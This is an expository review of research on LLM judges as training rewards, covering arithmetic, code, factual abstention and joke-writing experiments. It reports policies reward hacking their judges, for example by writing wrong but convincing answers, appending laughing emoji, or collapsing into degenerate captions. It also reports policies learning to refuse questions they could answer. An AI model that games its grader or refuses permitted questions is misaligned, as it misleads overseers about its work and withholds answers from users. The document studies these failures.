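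When Qwen3-1.7B judged one program per problem, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When it chose from 16 programs per problem, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Qwen3-8B still had a gap of 38 points. Llama 3.1 8B's gap depended almost entirely on the wording of the instructions. On the same programs, it was −11 points with a strict prompt and +72 points with a lenient one.

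The models' tendency to accept the same wrong answers was stronger in code than in arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the wrong programs, respectively. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong program about 7% of the time, but they did so 16.4% of the time.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain hardly helped. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong arithmetic answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which passed only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout, but it now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong ones. Its own answer was correct 97% of the time.

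The reason is that a wrong answer can pass this test only if the judge makes the same mistake, and a judge that solves 93% of the questions will rarely do so. The earlier figure of 71.9% shows that the judge had not been relying on its own solution, even when instructed to, and had apparently accepted answers because they looked plausible.

The 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 questions and represents about one accepted wrong answer, but the rate was the same on the full test set in a stricter version, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. That judge accepted 97% of the right answers. A Llama 3.1 8B judge also improved when it had to answer first, accepting about 3.5% of wrong answers. Some of the benefit may come from allowing the judge to reason at greater length. In the experiments with the Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while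 the judge that solved the problems itself could write 2,048 and use extended reasoning.

Zhou also used the stricter version as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate no longer rose unless accuracy did. Accuracy stayed flat, but it had also barely changed when the rewards came from the answer key.

Developers rarely use this method. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages. None of the 24 prompts for tasks where the method applies made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with the answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under a similar instruction.

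### What a judge that answers first cannot reward

Zhou notes that the remedy requires a judge that can solve the task. The matching rule implies a more exact limit, although the following derivation is an inference from the set-up and not a result in the paper. Suppose the policy answers question $q$ correctly with probability $p_q$ and the judge does so with probability $c_q$, independently. A correct answer passes only if the judge has reached it too, so the true-positive rate is

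$$t = \frac{\sum_q p_q\, c_q}{\sum_q p_q}.$$

The share of correct answers that the judge accepts is its own accuracy, weighted towards the questions that the policy tends to get right. Those are usually the easier ones, which would explain how a judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept 97% of the correct answers.

The judge rejects every correct answer to a question it cannot solve. If it always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40, and the policy is right half the time on each question, the judge accepts 60% of the policy's correct answers. On the 40 questions the judge can't solve, a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong answer earns the full reward if it matches the judge's own, so training moves the policy away from the correct answer and towards the judge's mistake.

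Rewarding a match in effect uses the judge's answers as the answer key. A policy might still become more accurate than the judge, as some students in weak-to-strong training became more accurate than their teachers. But it would have to generalise from the questions the judge got right, because the judge can never reward a better answer than its own.

The remedy lets a judge approve only what it has solved, so it gives up the advantage of checking an answer over producing one. A judge that can't find the factors of 8,051 could no longer approve them by multiplying. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the mathematics questions in *JudgeBench* far better than it solved them, and it would lose much of that ability under this rule.

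Chen and colleagues propose that ordinary reference-free judges behave in the same way without being told to, by silently solving the question and checking for agreement. If a question has $k$ possible answers, the judge solves it with probability $c$, and its errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, then

$$t = c, \qquad f = \frac{1-c}{k-1}.$$

The judge is useful only if $t$ exceeds $f$, which requires better accuracy than guessing ($c > 1/k$). Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of the five-option research mathematics questions, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Under the formula, Sonnet should rank a right answer above a wrong one at most 54% of the time, and it did so 49% of the time. Above-chance accuracy isn't enough if the judge and the policy favour the same wrong option, because $f$ is then higher than the formula gives.

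For an ordinary judge, this limit is a hypothesis, and one of the five comparisons went against it. Claude Haiku ranked answers to graduate-level science questions correctly 79% of the time, above the 69% limit implied by its own accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in question difficulty inflated the result, or that seeing a worked answer helped Haiku judge better than it could solve. The second explanation would mean that Haiku was doing more than comparing answers. A judge that must commit to its own answer and accept only exact matches cannot show this extra ability.

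### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Code provides direct evidence of the limit. When Zhou's judges had to write a solution before grading, the gap between pass rate and true success fell from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B. The gap rose from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Gozel found the same split with much stronger models. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 Python programs in rounds of eight, starting each new round from the two best programs of the previous one. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel measured how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

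| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that answered first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the interval task, the favoured programs merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described it correctly, and cited it as a reason for full marks. It had misunderstood the task rather than overlooked the error, and it often made the same error in its own code. In a separate test, it solved the interval task only once in three attempts. Having the judge answer first worked so well on this task partly because it happened to commit to a correct solution.

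In the duration task, Opus 4.8 failed all three attempts, and its committed solution accepted badly formed durations that it should have rejected. In one run, the programs' score on the hidden tests settled at 0.667, exactly the judge's own score, while the combined score was 0.99. In the other run, the programs recovered to 0.958. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts and, as an ordinary judge, gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs. Its knowledge of the task mattered more than its general capability. Two other tasks showed no effect because Sonnet 5 solved them from the start. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, recommends having a judge attempt the task before relying on its verdicts, a check that cost pennies in this case.

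### Agreement as a reward

Some training methods reward an answer for matching a consensus instead of using a model's verdict. They face the same limit, since they treat the consensus as the correct answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Performance improved at first, but later the reward jumped while accuracy on test problems collapsed, because the policy had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

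Other models' answers can make a better answer key than the policy's own if their mistakes differ from the policy's. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, training a small policy on the consensus of other models raised its accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 for training on its own majority answer and 5.5 for training on true labels. The advantage disappeared with a policy of 7 billion parameters, where other models' consensus added 8.5 points and the policy's own majority answer added 9.0. The larger policy's answers were presumably reliable enough to serve as a key.

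A few correct answers may be enough to keep a model from getting worse when it trains on its own verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on its own evaluations, its reasoning accuracy rose, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

Ordinary self-judging has also worked without any true answers. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B practised on integration problems it had written itself, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. It reached 43% on problems from an integration contest at MIT. The paper describes this as an 8% improvement over the base model, though the base model's score was low partly because of formatting errors. Integration suits this kind of training unusually well because a judge can check a proposed integral by differentiating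 it, which is much easier than finding the integral itself.

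## What a factual judge passes on to the model it trains

In arithmetic and code, policies trained on a judge's verdicts learned to get wrong answers accepted. A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, because a policy allowed to say "I don't know" can learn to say that instead. Yue and Vance studied both kinds of error across 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), to find out which of a judge's verdicts change a policy's answers to questions it never saw in training.

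### Answering or saying "I don't know"

The policies, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained one policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from a single collection (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open), with a fairly strong penalty for straying from the starting policy. Yue and Vance then tested the policy on about 750 other questions.

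The rewards came from several kinds of grader:

- an answer key, which compared the wording of an answer with a list of accepted answers;
- five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Granite families, which gave the probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer;
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, also without a reference answer;
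- the Qwen judge with the reference answer in its prompt;
- artificial graders with planted errors, such as a copy of one judge's verdicts with a few changed by hand;
- the policy's own vote, which rewarded the answer that most of its samples had given before training.

Yue and Vance scored every policy by its true reward. They assigned the same reward values according to whether each answer was actually correct, then multiplied the average by 100. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer key or passed a separate check by Sonnet. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of the items they could settle.

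At the usual probability threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers on PopQA, including a third to a half of the wrong ones. Policies trained on these verdicts learned to answer nearly every question. To teach them to abstain, Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They also used a "key-matched" threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

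A strict threshold forces a judge to reject correct answers. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were correct before training. A judge that accepts 35 answers in 100 must reject at least 48 of the 83 correct ones, or 58%, even if it ranks the answers perfectly. Judges can differ only in which correct answers they reject beyond this minimum and in how many wrong ones they accept.

### Verdicts on single answers

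Policies memorised wrong answers that a judge had rewarded, but mostly for the questions they had trained on. On those questions, judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. The effect was clearer with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a policy could learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of its policies' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

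In the arithmetic experiments, policies did learn to write wrong answers that convinced judges on new questions. Those answers included working, which gave the policy more room to be persuasive than a reply of a few words. Yue and Vance also found that policies carry the form of their answers over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and it got right about a third of the answered questions that it had previously got wrong. The preferred form happened to help there, but a policy could learn a harmful one in the same way.

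A grader's correct verdicts might teach a policy which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one under a simple rule. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and replaced its answer with "I don't know" on the questions where the fewest samples agreed with the most common answer. They set the number of replacements to match how often the trained policy says "I don't know". The table breaks down the difference in true reward, in points.

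| Source of reward | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Choice of answers to withhold | Total, compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen judge with the reference | +1.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Policy's own vote | +0.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

(The totals include small effects from questions that the untrained policy left unanswered.)

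Even when the graders had the correct answers, training did not make policies better than the rule at choosing what to withhold. The trained policies withheld more of the untrained policy's confident errors, but also more of its confident correct answers, which were six times as common.

The corrections in the table overstate what the policies gained from the graders' knowledge, because training on the policy's own vote, which contained no outside information, also changed some answers. Sonnet's policies gained a net 0.5 points from changed answers, while the own-vote policies lost 0.3, so Sonnet's knowledge added about 0.8 points. By the same comparison, the answer key added 0.4 points and the judge with the reference added 1.2. All three gains are roughly one more correct answer per hundred new questions. Training still helped in practice, because the policy could now do in one attempt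 what had previously taken 32 samples and a vote.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found a similar result with TruthRL, another method that trains models to answer or abstain. On average, the untrained model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL's models abstained. Choosing the same number of questions by how much sampled answers agreed in meaning gave 84.6%. But training changed the answers themselves more than it did in Yue and Vance's study, adding about five correct answers for every hundred given.

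*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. It trained the same Qwen and Llama models, plus OLMo 2 7B, on up to 10,000 questions, and the models could not abstain. The judge saw the reference answer, and the penalty for straying from the starting policy was weighted at 0.001, against 0.2 in Yue and Vance's runs. Accuracy on unseen facts rose by about 10 points on average in three of four collections. Yang and colleagues attribute this to easier recall of facts that the models already held. After training, the models found as many correct answers in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before, and the difference between the trained and untrained models narrowed greatly at 256 attempts.

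The rate of one corrected answer per hundred therefore results from Yue and Vance's cautious training, not from a general limit. Their strong penalty also kept the policies from losing knowledge. Without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 75% to 39%.

### Twelve answers about former states

A judge's verdicts influenced the policy much more strongly when they followed a pattern that the policy could detect in the question. Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers at its strictest threshold.

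Yue and Vance wrote a separate test on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all of the present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 capitals but only 1% of the present-day ones. For example, before training it named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training, it refused to answer that question in all six runs but still gave the capital of Kazakhstan.

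The Qwen policy refused to name 82% of the former-state capitals it had known. With the Mistral, Gemma and OLMo judges at the same strictness, Llama refused 89% to 94% and Qwen 53% to 64%. Some of this loss comes from strictness alone. When Yue and Vance made the answer key reject correct answers at random, so that policies abstained as often as they did with the judges, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%.

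The judge often rejected correct answers to questions it could answer itself. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but at this strictness it accepted only answers above 98%. When Yue and Vance asked the Qwen judge TriviaQA questions directly, it correctly answered 67% to 81% of those for which it had rejected a policy's correct answer, compared with 93% to 96% of those for which it had accepted one. Missing knowledge explains some of the rejections, but most came from applying a strict threshold to mild uncertainty.

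To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance used two graders that copied a judge's rejections and changed only those twelve. One copied the Mistral judge at its strictest threshold. The other, used only with Llama, copied the Qwen judge at the key-matched threshold. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that the policies refused on the separate test.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Strict grader: Llama | Strict grader: Qwen | Key-matched grader: Llama |
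|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | – |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The key-matched result is the most striking because the policies abstained on only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions. The verdicts on twelve of the 750 questions decided whether Llama would answer questions about former-state capitals. Three runs refused 0%, 1% and 13% of these questions when the twelve answers were accepted, and 79%, 93% and 100% when they were rejected.

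When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, the Llama policy trained with the Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer. Training had suppressed answers that the policy could already produce, so this differs from a blind spot that a policy and judge share from the start.

### How a judge's doubt grows

Policies often went further than the judges that trained them. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy it trained refused to give 89% of those answers for former states but only 5% for present-day states. At the strictest threshold, Llama refused to give between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

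The reward partly explains this. Suppose a policy can recognise only what kind of question it faces. If the judge accepts 54% of its answers to that kind, answering earns 0.54 on average, slightly more than the 0.5 for abstaining, so the policy should always answer. If the judge accepts 16%, the policy should never answer. A difference in acceptance rates between two kinds of question thus becomes a fixed rule about which kind to answer. But this calculation does not explain the differences between judges. At the key-matched threshold, the Mistral and OLMo judges each rejected five of the twelve training answers, yet Llama refused 38% of the former-state capitals after training with Mistral and only 7% after training with OLMo.

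A developer might well choose the key-matched threshold. With the Qwen and Mistral judges, Llama earned almost as much true reward at this threshold as at the default (81 to 82, against 82) and gave about a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused 42% (Qwen) and 38% (Mistral) of the questions about former-state capitals, compared with 4% to 5% after equally strict random rejections. The refusal rate ranged from 10% to 68% across five runs with the Qwen judge, so the loss is a serious risk at this threshold but not a certainty.

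Accuracy and the overall rate of abstention would not reveal the problem. Averaged over the test questions, policies trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred questions, and policies trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The judges changed which questions the policies refused without increasing the number of refusals. A developer could find the loss by counting refusals separately for each kind of question. Before training, the developer could also look for kinds of question on which the judge rejects many answers that the untrained policy gives consistently.

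Judges from different companies can also be combined. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of all five small judges, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than any one of them did. At the strictest setting, this jury still rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. The Qwen policy refused 85% of the capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. Judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three main judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A more lenient jury rejected only two to four of the 12 former-state answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

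They found a similar result in another category, questions of the form "In what country is X?" They tested the trained policies on 2,569 new PopQA questions and looked at those that the untrained policy had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples. Llama refused 83% of these country questions after training with the strict judges, 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At Llama's key-matched threshold, however, the judges caused no more refusals than random rejections did.

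Both categories come from the same collection, and most comparisons use only two to six runs. Yue and Vance also looked for a suitable open-ended task and tried requests that a model could either answer or refuse. They trained no policy on this task because the judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories. Their results therefore can't show whether a judge's doubts carry over in the same way to policies that write longer or more creative answers.

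An answer key can cause unnecessary refusals too. On NQ-open, the key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because their wording did not match its short reference answers. These rejections affected all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs said "I don't know" to everything. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), such collapses happen because the training signal disappears once every sampled reply is the same refusal, and because the penalty that should pull the policy back fails. Unlike the policies that refused questions about former-state capitals, the four Qwen policies had also lost knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked their refusals, they answered only 4% of new questions correctly, versus 26% for the untrained model.

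### Using the policy's own vote as the reward

If policies gain so little from a grader's knowledge, they might do as well with a grader that has none. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question before training. If at least 20 agreed, that answer served as the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This required no labels or judge. The table averages true reward over the two policies and three collections, excluding runs that ended in refusing everything where other runs did not.

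| Source of reward | Average true reward | Known former-state capitals refused: Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 66.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 70.1 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 69.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 66.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 68.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 66.0 | 82% | 98% |

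The policy's own vote came within 0.2 points of the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above), and none of its 18 runs collapsed. It did better on average than the Qwen judge at any of the three thresholds, and it preserved most of the capitals. A judge of the policy's own size can therefore be worse than no judge for teaching a policy when to abstain.

The answer key performed poorly on NQ-open, which makes the own vote look better by comparison. The own vote beat the key there by 2.6 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, but averaged 1.2 points below it on the other two collections. Policies trained by better-informed graders did better than both. Those trained by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the own-vote policies, and those trained by the judge with the reference scored 3.1 points higher.

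How well the policy's own vote works also depends on how well agreement among its samples predicts a correct answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen was overconfident. Answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time, but the vote still rewarded them. The trained policy answered nearly every question and scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 removed the shortfall in two earlier runs. But finding the right threshold requires labelled questions, and estimates based on 100 of them varied widely.

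Other methods that reward agreement have been less stable, as in the self-training experiment where reward rose while accuracy collapsed. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that rewarding agreement with the majority of a policy's current samples drives the policy towards its initial majority answer, even if that answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) calls such rewards brittle and dependent on the model, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without labels works. Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training and rewarded abstention wherever the samples disagreed. Both choices probably helped, because the policy could not change the answers it was graded against and did not have to adopt a doubtful majority answer.

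A vote among a policy's own answers still can't reward a correct answer that the policy rarely gives. Yang and colleagues found that such answers can matter a great deal for improving recall. When they trained policies only on questions for which no correct answer had appeared in 128 samples, they got about 83% of the gain from the full training set. Correct answers occasionally appeared during training, and the judge could reward them because it had the reference, whereas a vote taken before training would have rejected them all.

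## Training models to be funny

Researchers can check a policy's answers to factual questions against known answers. To find out whether training has made a policy funnier, they have to show its jokes to people, and few experiments so far have done so. Most report a rising score from the judge model, which shows only that the policy has learned to write jokes that the judge scores highly.

### Jokes that only the judge found funny

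The GPT-4.1 joke experiment on LessWrong is the simplest case. Qwen3-8B wrote a group of jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The first prompt asked, "On a scale from 1 to 5, how funny is this joke?" Qwen soon began repeating classic jokes endlessly, so the experimenter wrote two longer prompts that took originality into account.

The first of these scored humour and originality separately. Scores rose, and the jokes turned into strings of absurd events. Qwen also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end. One joke had a tiny alien spaceship tacked on, and GPT-4.1 gave it 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

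The second asked GPT-4.1 only how funny the joke was, but told it to consider originality. Scores rose again, to as high as 9 out of 10, and Qwen began to write about people the devil had scammed. The experimenter went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained for several more hours. The winning joke starts with a cat and a laser pointer, moves through wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and a union of mice, and ends with a LinkedIn message sent by mistake.

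The evidence that the jokes were bad is that the experimenter and the people who commented on the post did not find them funny. This is weak evidence because nobody ran a blind test with a panel of readers, but the events in the winning joke clearly have little to do with one another.

### How much depends on the question

One commenter asked Claude 3.7 to rate the winning joke. Claude gave it 6 out of 10 but could not explain what was funny about it. The commenter asked again, saying that Claude would see many jokes, some good and some bad, and should be completely honest about each. This time Claude gave the joke 3 out of 10 and accurately criticised it, saying that the story jumps between unrelated ideas and the last line seems tacked on. Claude could evidently recognise these faults, so part of the failure may lie in how people prompt the judge.

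Other attempts were less encouraging. A second commenter also got Claude to identify the joke as disjointed, but Claude still scored it 7. A third had o4-mini write a joke in which everything before the last sentence had to be set-up. In the joke, someone spends weeks sequencing wheat proteins before realising that they were looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The commenter could find no joke there, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly lower.

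A franker judge would not necessarily train a better policy. Taking three points off every joke's score would change nothing under GRPO, because it uses only the relative scores within a group. To improve training, the prompt has to lower the scores of bad jokes more than those of good ones, and testing it on a single bad joke can't show whether it does.

Another experiment reversed the reward and trained models to write the least funny joke. Phi-4-reasoning produced a question about a coffee bean followed by a long run of meaningless syllables. The joke came with a note that everyone considers it one of the least funny jokes, and o4-mini gave it full marks for being unfunny. A judge can therefore tell that gibberish isn't funny, at least when it comes with such a note.

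### Rewarding predicted laughter

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) based its reward on how likely a model was to laugh, rather than on a judge's rating. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, chatted with a partner model about an office task such as sorting a supply closet. On some turns the partner teased it, complained or made a joke. The policy was told only to reply naturally in one or two sentences. After each reply, a third model, GLM-4.5-Air, continued the conversation as another participant, and the reward depended on the probability that its response would begin with laughter.

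If $L_j$ is the natural logarithm of that probability after the policy's reply $j$, the humour score for that reply is

$$t_j = \max\left(0,\ 1 + \frac{L_j}{18.4}\right),$$

and the humour score for the whole conversation, $T$, is the average of $t_j$ over the policy's replies.

A reply scores 0.5 if the chance of laughter is about one in 10,000, and zero if it is one in 100 million or less. For evaluation, Larson combined $T$ with three checks on the replies:

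$$C = F\,(1-S)\,(1+0.5\,T)\,B.$$

$F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, and $S$ measures how much the policy repeats itself. $B$ is 1 if every reply passes two format checks and 0 otherwise.

Larson recorded the targets before each of three training runs. Each run after the first continued from the previous run's model. The table shows changes from the original model, measured on conversations the policy had not trained on.

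| Run | Combined score | Target | Humour score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.0593 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Second, with more weight on humour | +0.0257 | 0.03 | +0.0032 | 0.015 |
| Third | +0.0903 | 0.02 | +0.0092 | 0.015 |
| Third, on two new sets of conversations | +0.0951 and +0.1092 | 0.02 | +0.0148 and +0.0086 | 0.015 |

The combined score rose by 0.0903, but very little of the gain came from humour. $T$ rose by 0.0092 and has a weight of one half in the formula, so it can account for only about 0.005 of the gain. About two thirds of the gain came from a drop in conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The policy had mainly learned to stay on topic, avoid repetition and keep to the format.

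The humour gain was also small in absolute terms. It made the audience model about 18% more likely to laugh after a typical reply, for example raising the probability from 10 in 100,000 to 12. The target corresponds to an increase of about 32%. All three measurements of the final policy showed a gain, so it probably learned to make the audience model slightly more likely to laugh. No people rated the conversations, and Larson does not claim that they would find the trained model funnier.

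In both experiments the policy and the judge came from different model families, Qwen and GPT in one and Qwen and GLM in the other. The results are therefore evidence that judges of humour are weak, but they can't show whether a judge shares blind spots with a policy from its own family. To test that, researchers would need to train the same policy against judges from its own family and from others, matched for how well they predict people's choices, and then ask people which jokes they prefer.

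### Shortcuts to a laugh

The audience model was easy to influence. When Larson added "Haha!" to the end of a reply, the predicted probability of laughter rose by a factor of nearly 600 on average. Laughter from the partner also raised the humour score of the policy's next reply by about 0.10, eleven times the gain from training. This happened because a model continuing a conversation in which people are laughing tends to generate more laughter.

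Larson responded by removing a list of laughter expressions from both speakers' lines before the audience model read them, but three emoji and one emoticon that were not on the list still raised the score considerably. Removing laughter may also discard information that matters to human audiences, since people may find something funnier when others are laughing.

These were deliberate tests, and the trained policy showed no sign of using the gaps. In another project, a policy found such a shortcut by itself. One developer trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write jokes in the style of people who are constantly online. The developer first fine-tuned it on 48,000 examples from Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and university humour magazines. During reinforcement learning, a Qwen3-30B judge scored each joke on seven criteria, such as whether it named specific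 people and whether it committed to one premise and built on it. Within a few hundred steps, the model was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji because this raised its scores. The developer added an eighth criterion that gave an automatic zero to any joke containing signs of laughter, hedging or phrases typical of AI writing.

Splitting "funny" into smaller questions gives the judge criteria it can check, but a joke can meet criteria such as naming real people and sticking to its premise without being funny. The developer published 20 samples and preferred the results to earlier attempts. Some of the samples work as jokes, including an observation that enemies become lovers in fiction while lovers become enemies in life. But the developer reports no ratings by other people and no blind comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, so it isn't known whether reinforcement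 learning made the jokes funnier or most of the improvement had already come from the selected writing.

Larson also tried to reward surprise directly, using a test that predicted an ordinary reply and one with a twist. It accepted the policy's reply if its meaning was far from the ordinary reply and closer to the one with a twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words were in random order. A second check, which measured how plausible the wording was, separated the scrambled replies from real ones perfectly.

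Together, however, the two checks also rejected some of the witty replies, perhaps because good jokes often use words to which a language model assigns a low probability. The combination failed other tests too, and Larson never used it in training. As this attempt shows, each rule added to repair a weak reward can exclude some of the behaviour that the developer wants.

### Training on readers' ratings

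Human ratings should help if the main problem is that a judge doesn't know what people find funny. The largest source of such ratings is the *New Yorker* magazine's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and other readers rate them unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

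They used the data to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, in several ways. The model wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons, based on a written description. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each set of ten with ten captions from the middle of the contest's ranking. In a separate test, GPT-4o picked the best caption from each set and compared those two captions. The table shows how often the model's captions won.

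| Method | Whole set | Best caption |
|---|---|---|
| Model before caption training | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning on human captions | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with a reward model | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Original model, with the reward model selecting captions | 35.7% | 10.4% |

Selecting captions by the reward model's scores improved the sets as a whole, so the reward model had learned something useful. Training against those scores with PPO raised them but only returned the policy to its performance before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model could rank reasonable captions but became unreliable as PPO moved the policy towards unusual ones. Small changes of wording can also ruin a joke, which leaves little room for error. The competition entry by Tikhonov and Ivanov, which achieved the best result with human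 judges, used its preference model only to select jokes.

DPO did better than PPO here, the reverse of the result for summaries in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. That paper's explanation would predict this if the audience's taste in captions is so complicated that a reward model can't learn it more easily than a policy can. But the evidence comes from one small model, and differences of a few points on 91 cartoons could be due to chance.

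People did not judge any of these trained models, only Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024, whose captions they compared with the ten highest-rated human captions. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 34% of the time, and a former cartoon editor of the *New Yorker* preferred them 1.6% of the time. The editor also found the human captions better phrased and more concise. GPT-4 Turbo chose Claude's captions over the same top ten 54% of the time, so its judgments are poor evidence that DPO made Mistral's captions funnier to people.

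### A trained humour judge and 920 rankings

*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, did ask people. Lange trained a Bradley–Terry judge on the *New Yorker* ratings, using BLIP-2, a model that processes both images and text. The judge picked the higher-rated caption in 64.65% of test pairs. Lange then fine-tuned the policy, Qwen3-4B, on highly rated human captions before training it with GRPO. The reward combined the judge's score with a measure of whether a caption was both surprising and relevant to the cartoon.

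At a low learning rate, training barely changed the policy. Across several random seeds, more than 70% of its captions were identical to those of the fine-tuned model it started from. At higher learning rates, the judge's average score rose from 0.846 to as much as 1.093, but the policy then gave the same caption for every cartoon. One run produced the word "sorry" 44 times, and others produced strings such as "myth myth myth", all of which the judge scored above normal captions.

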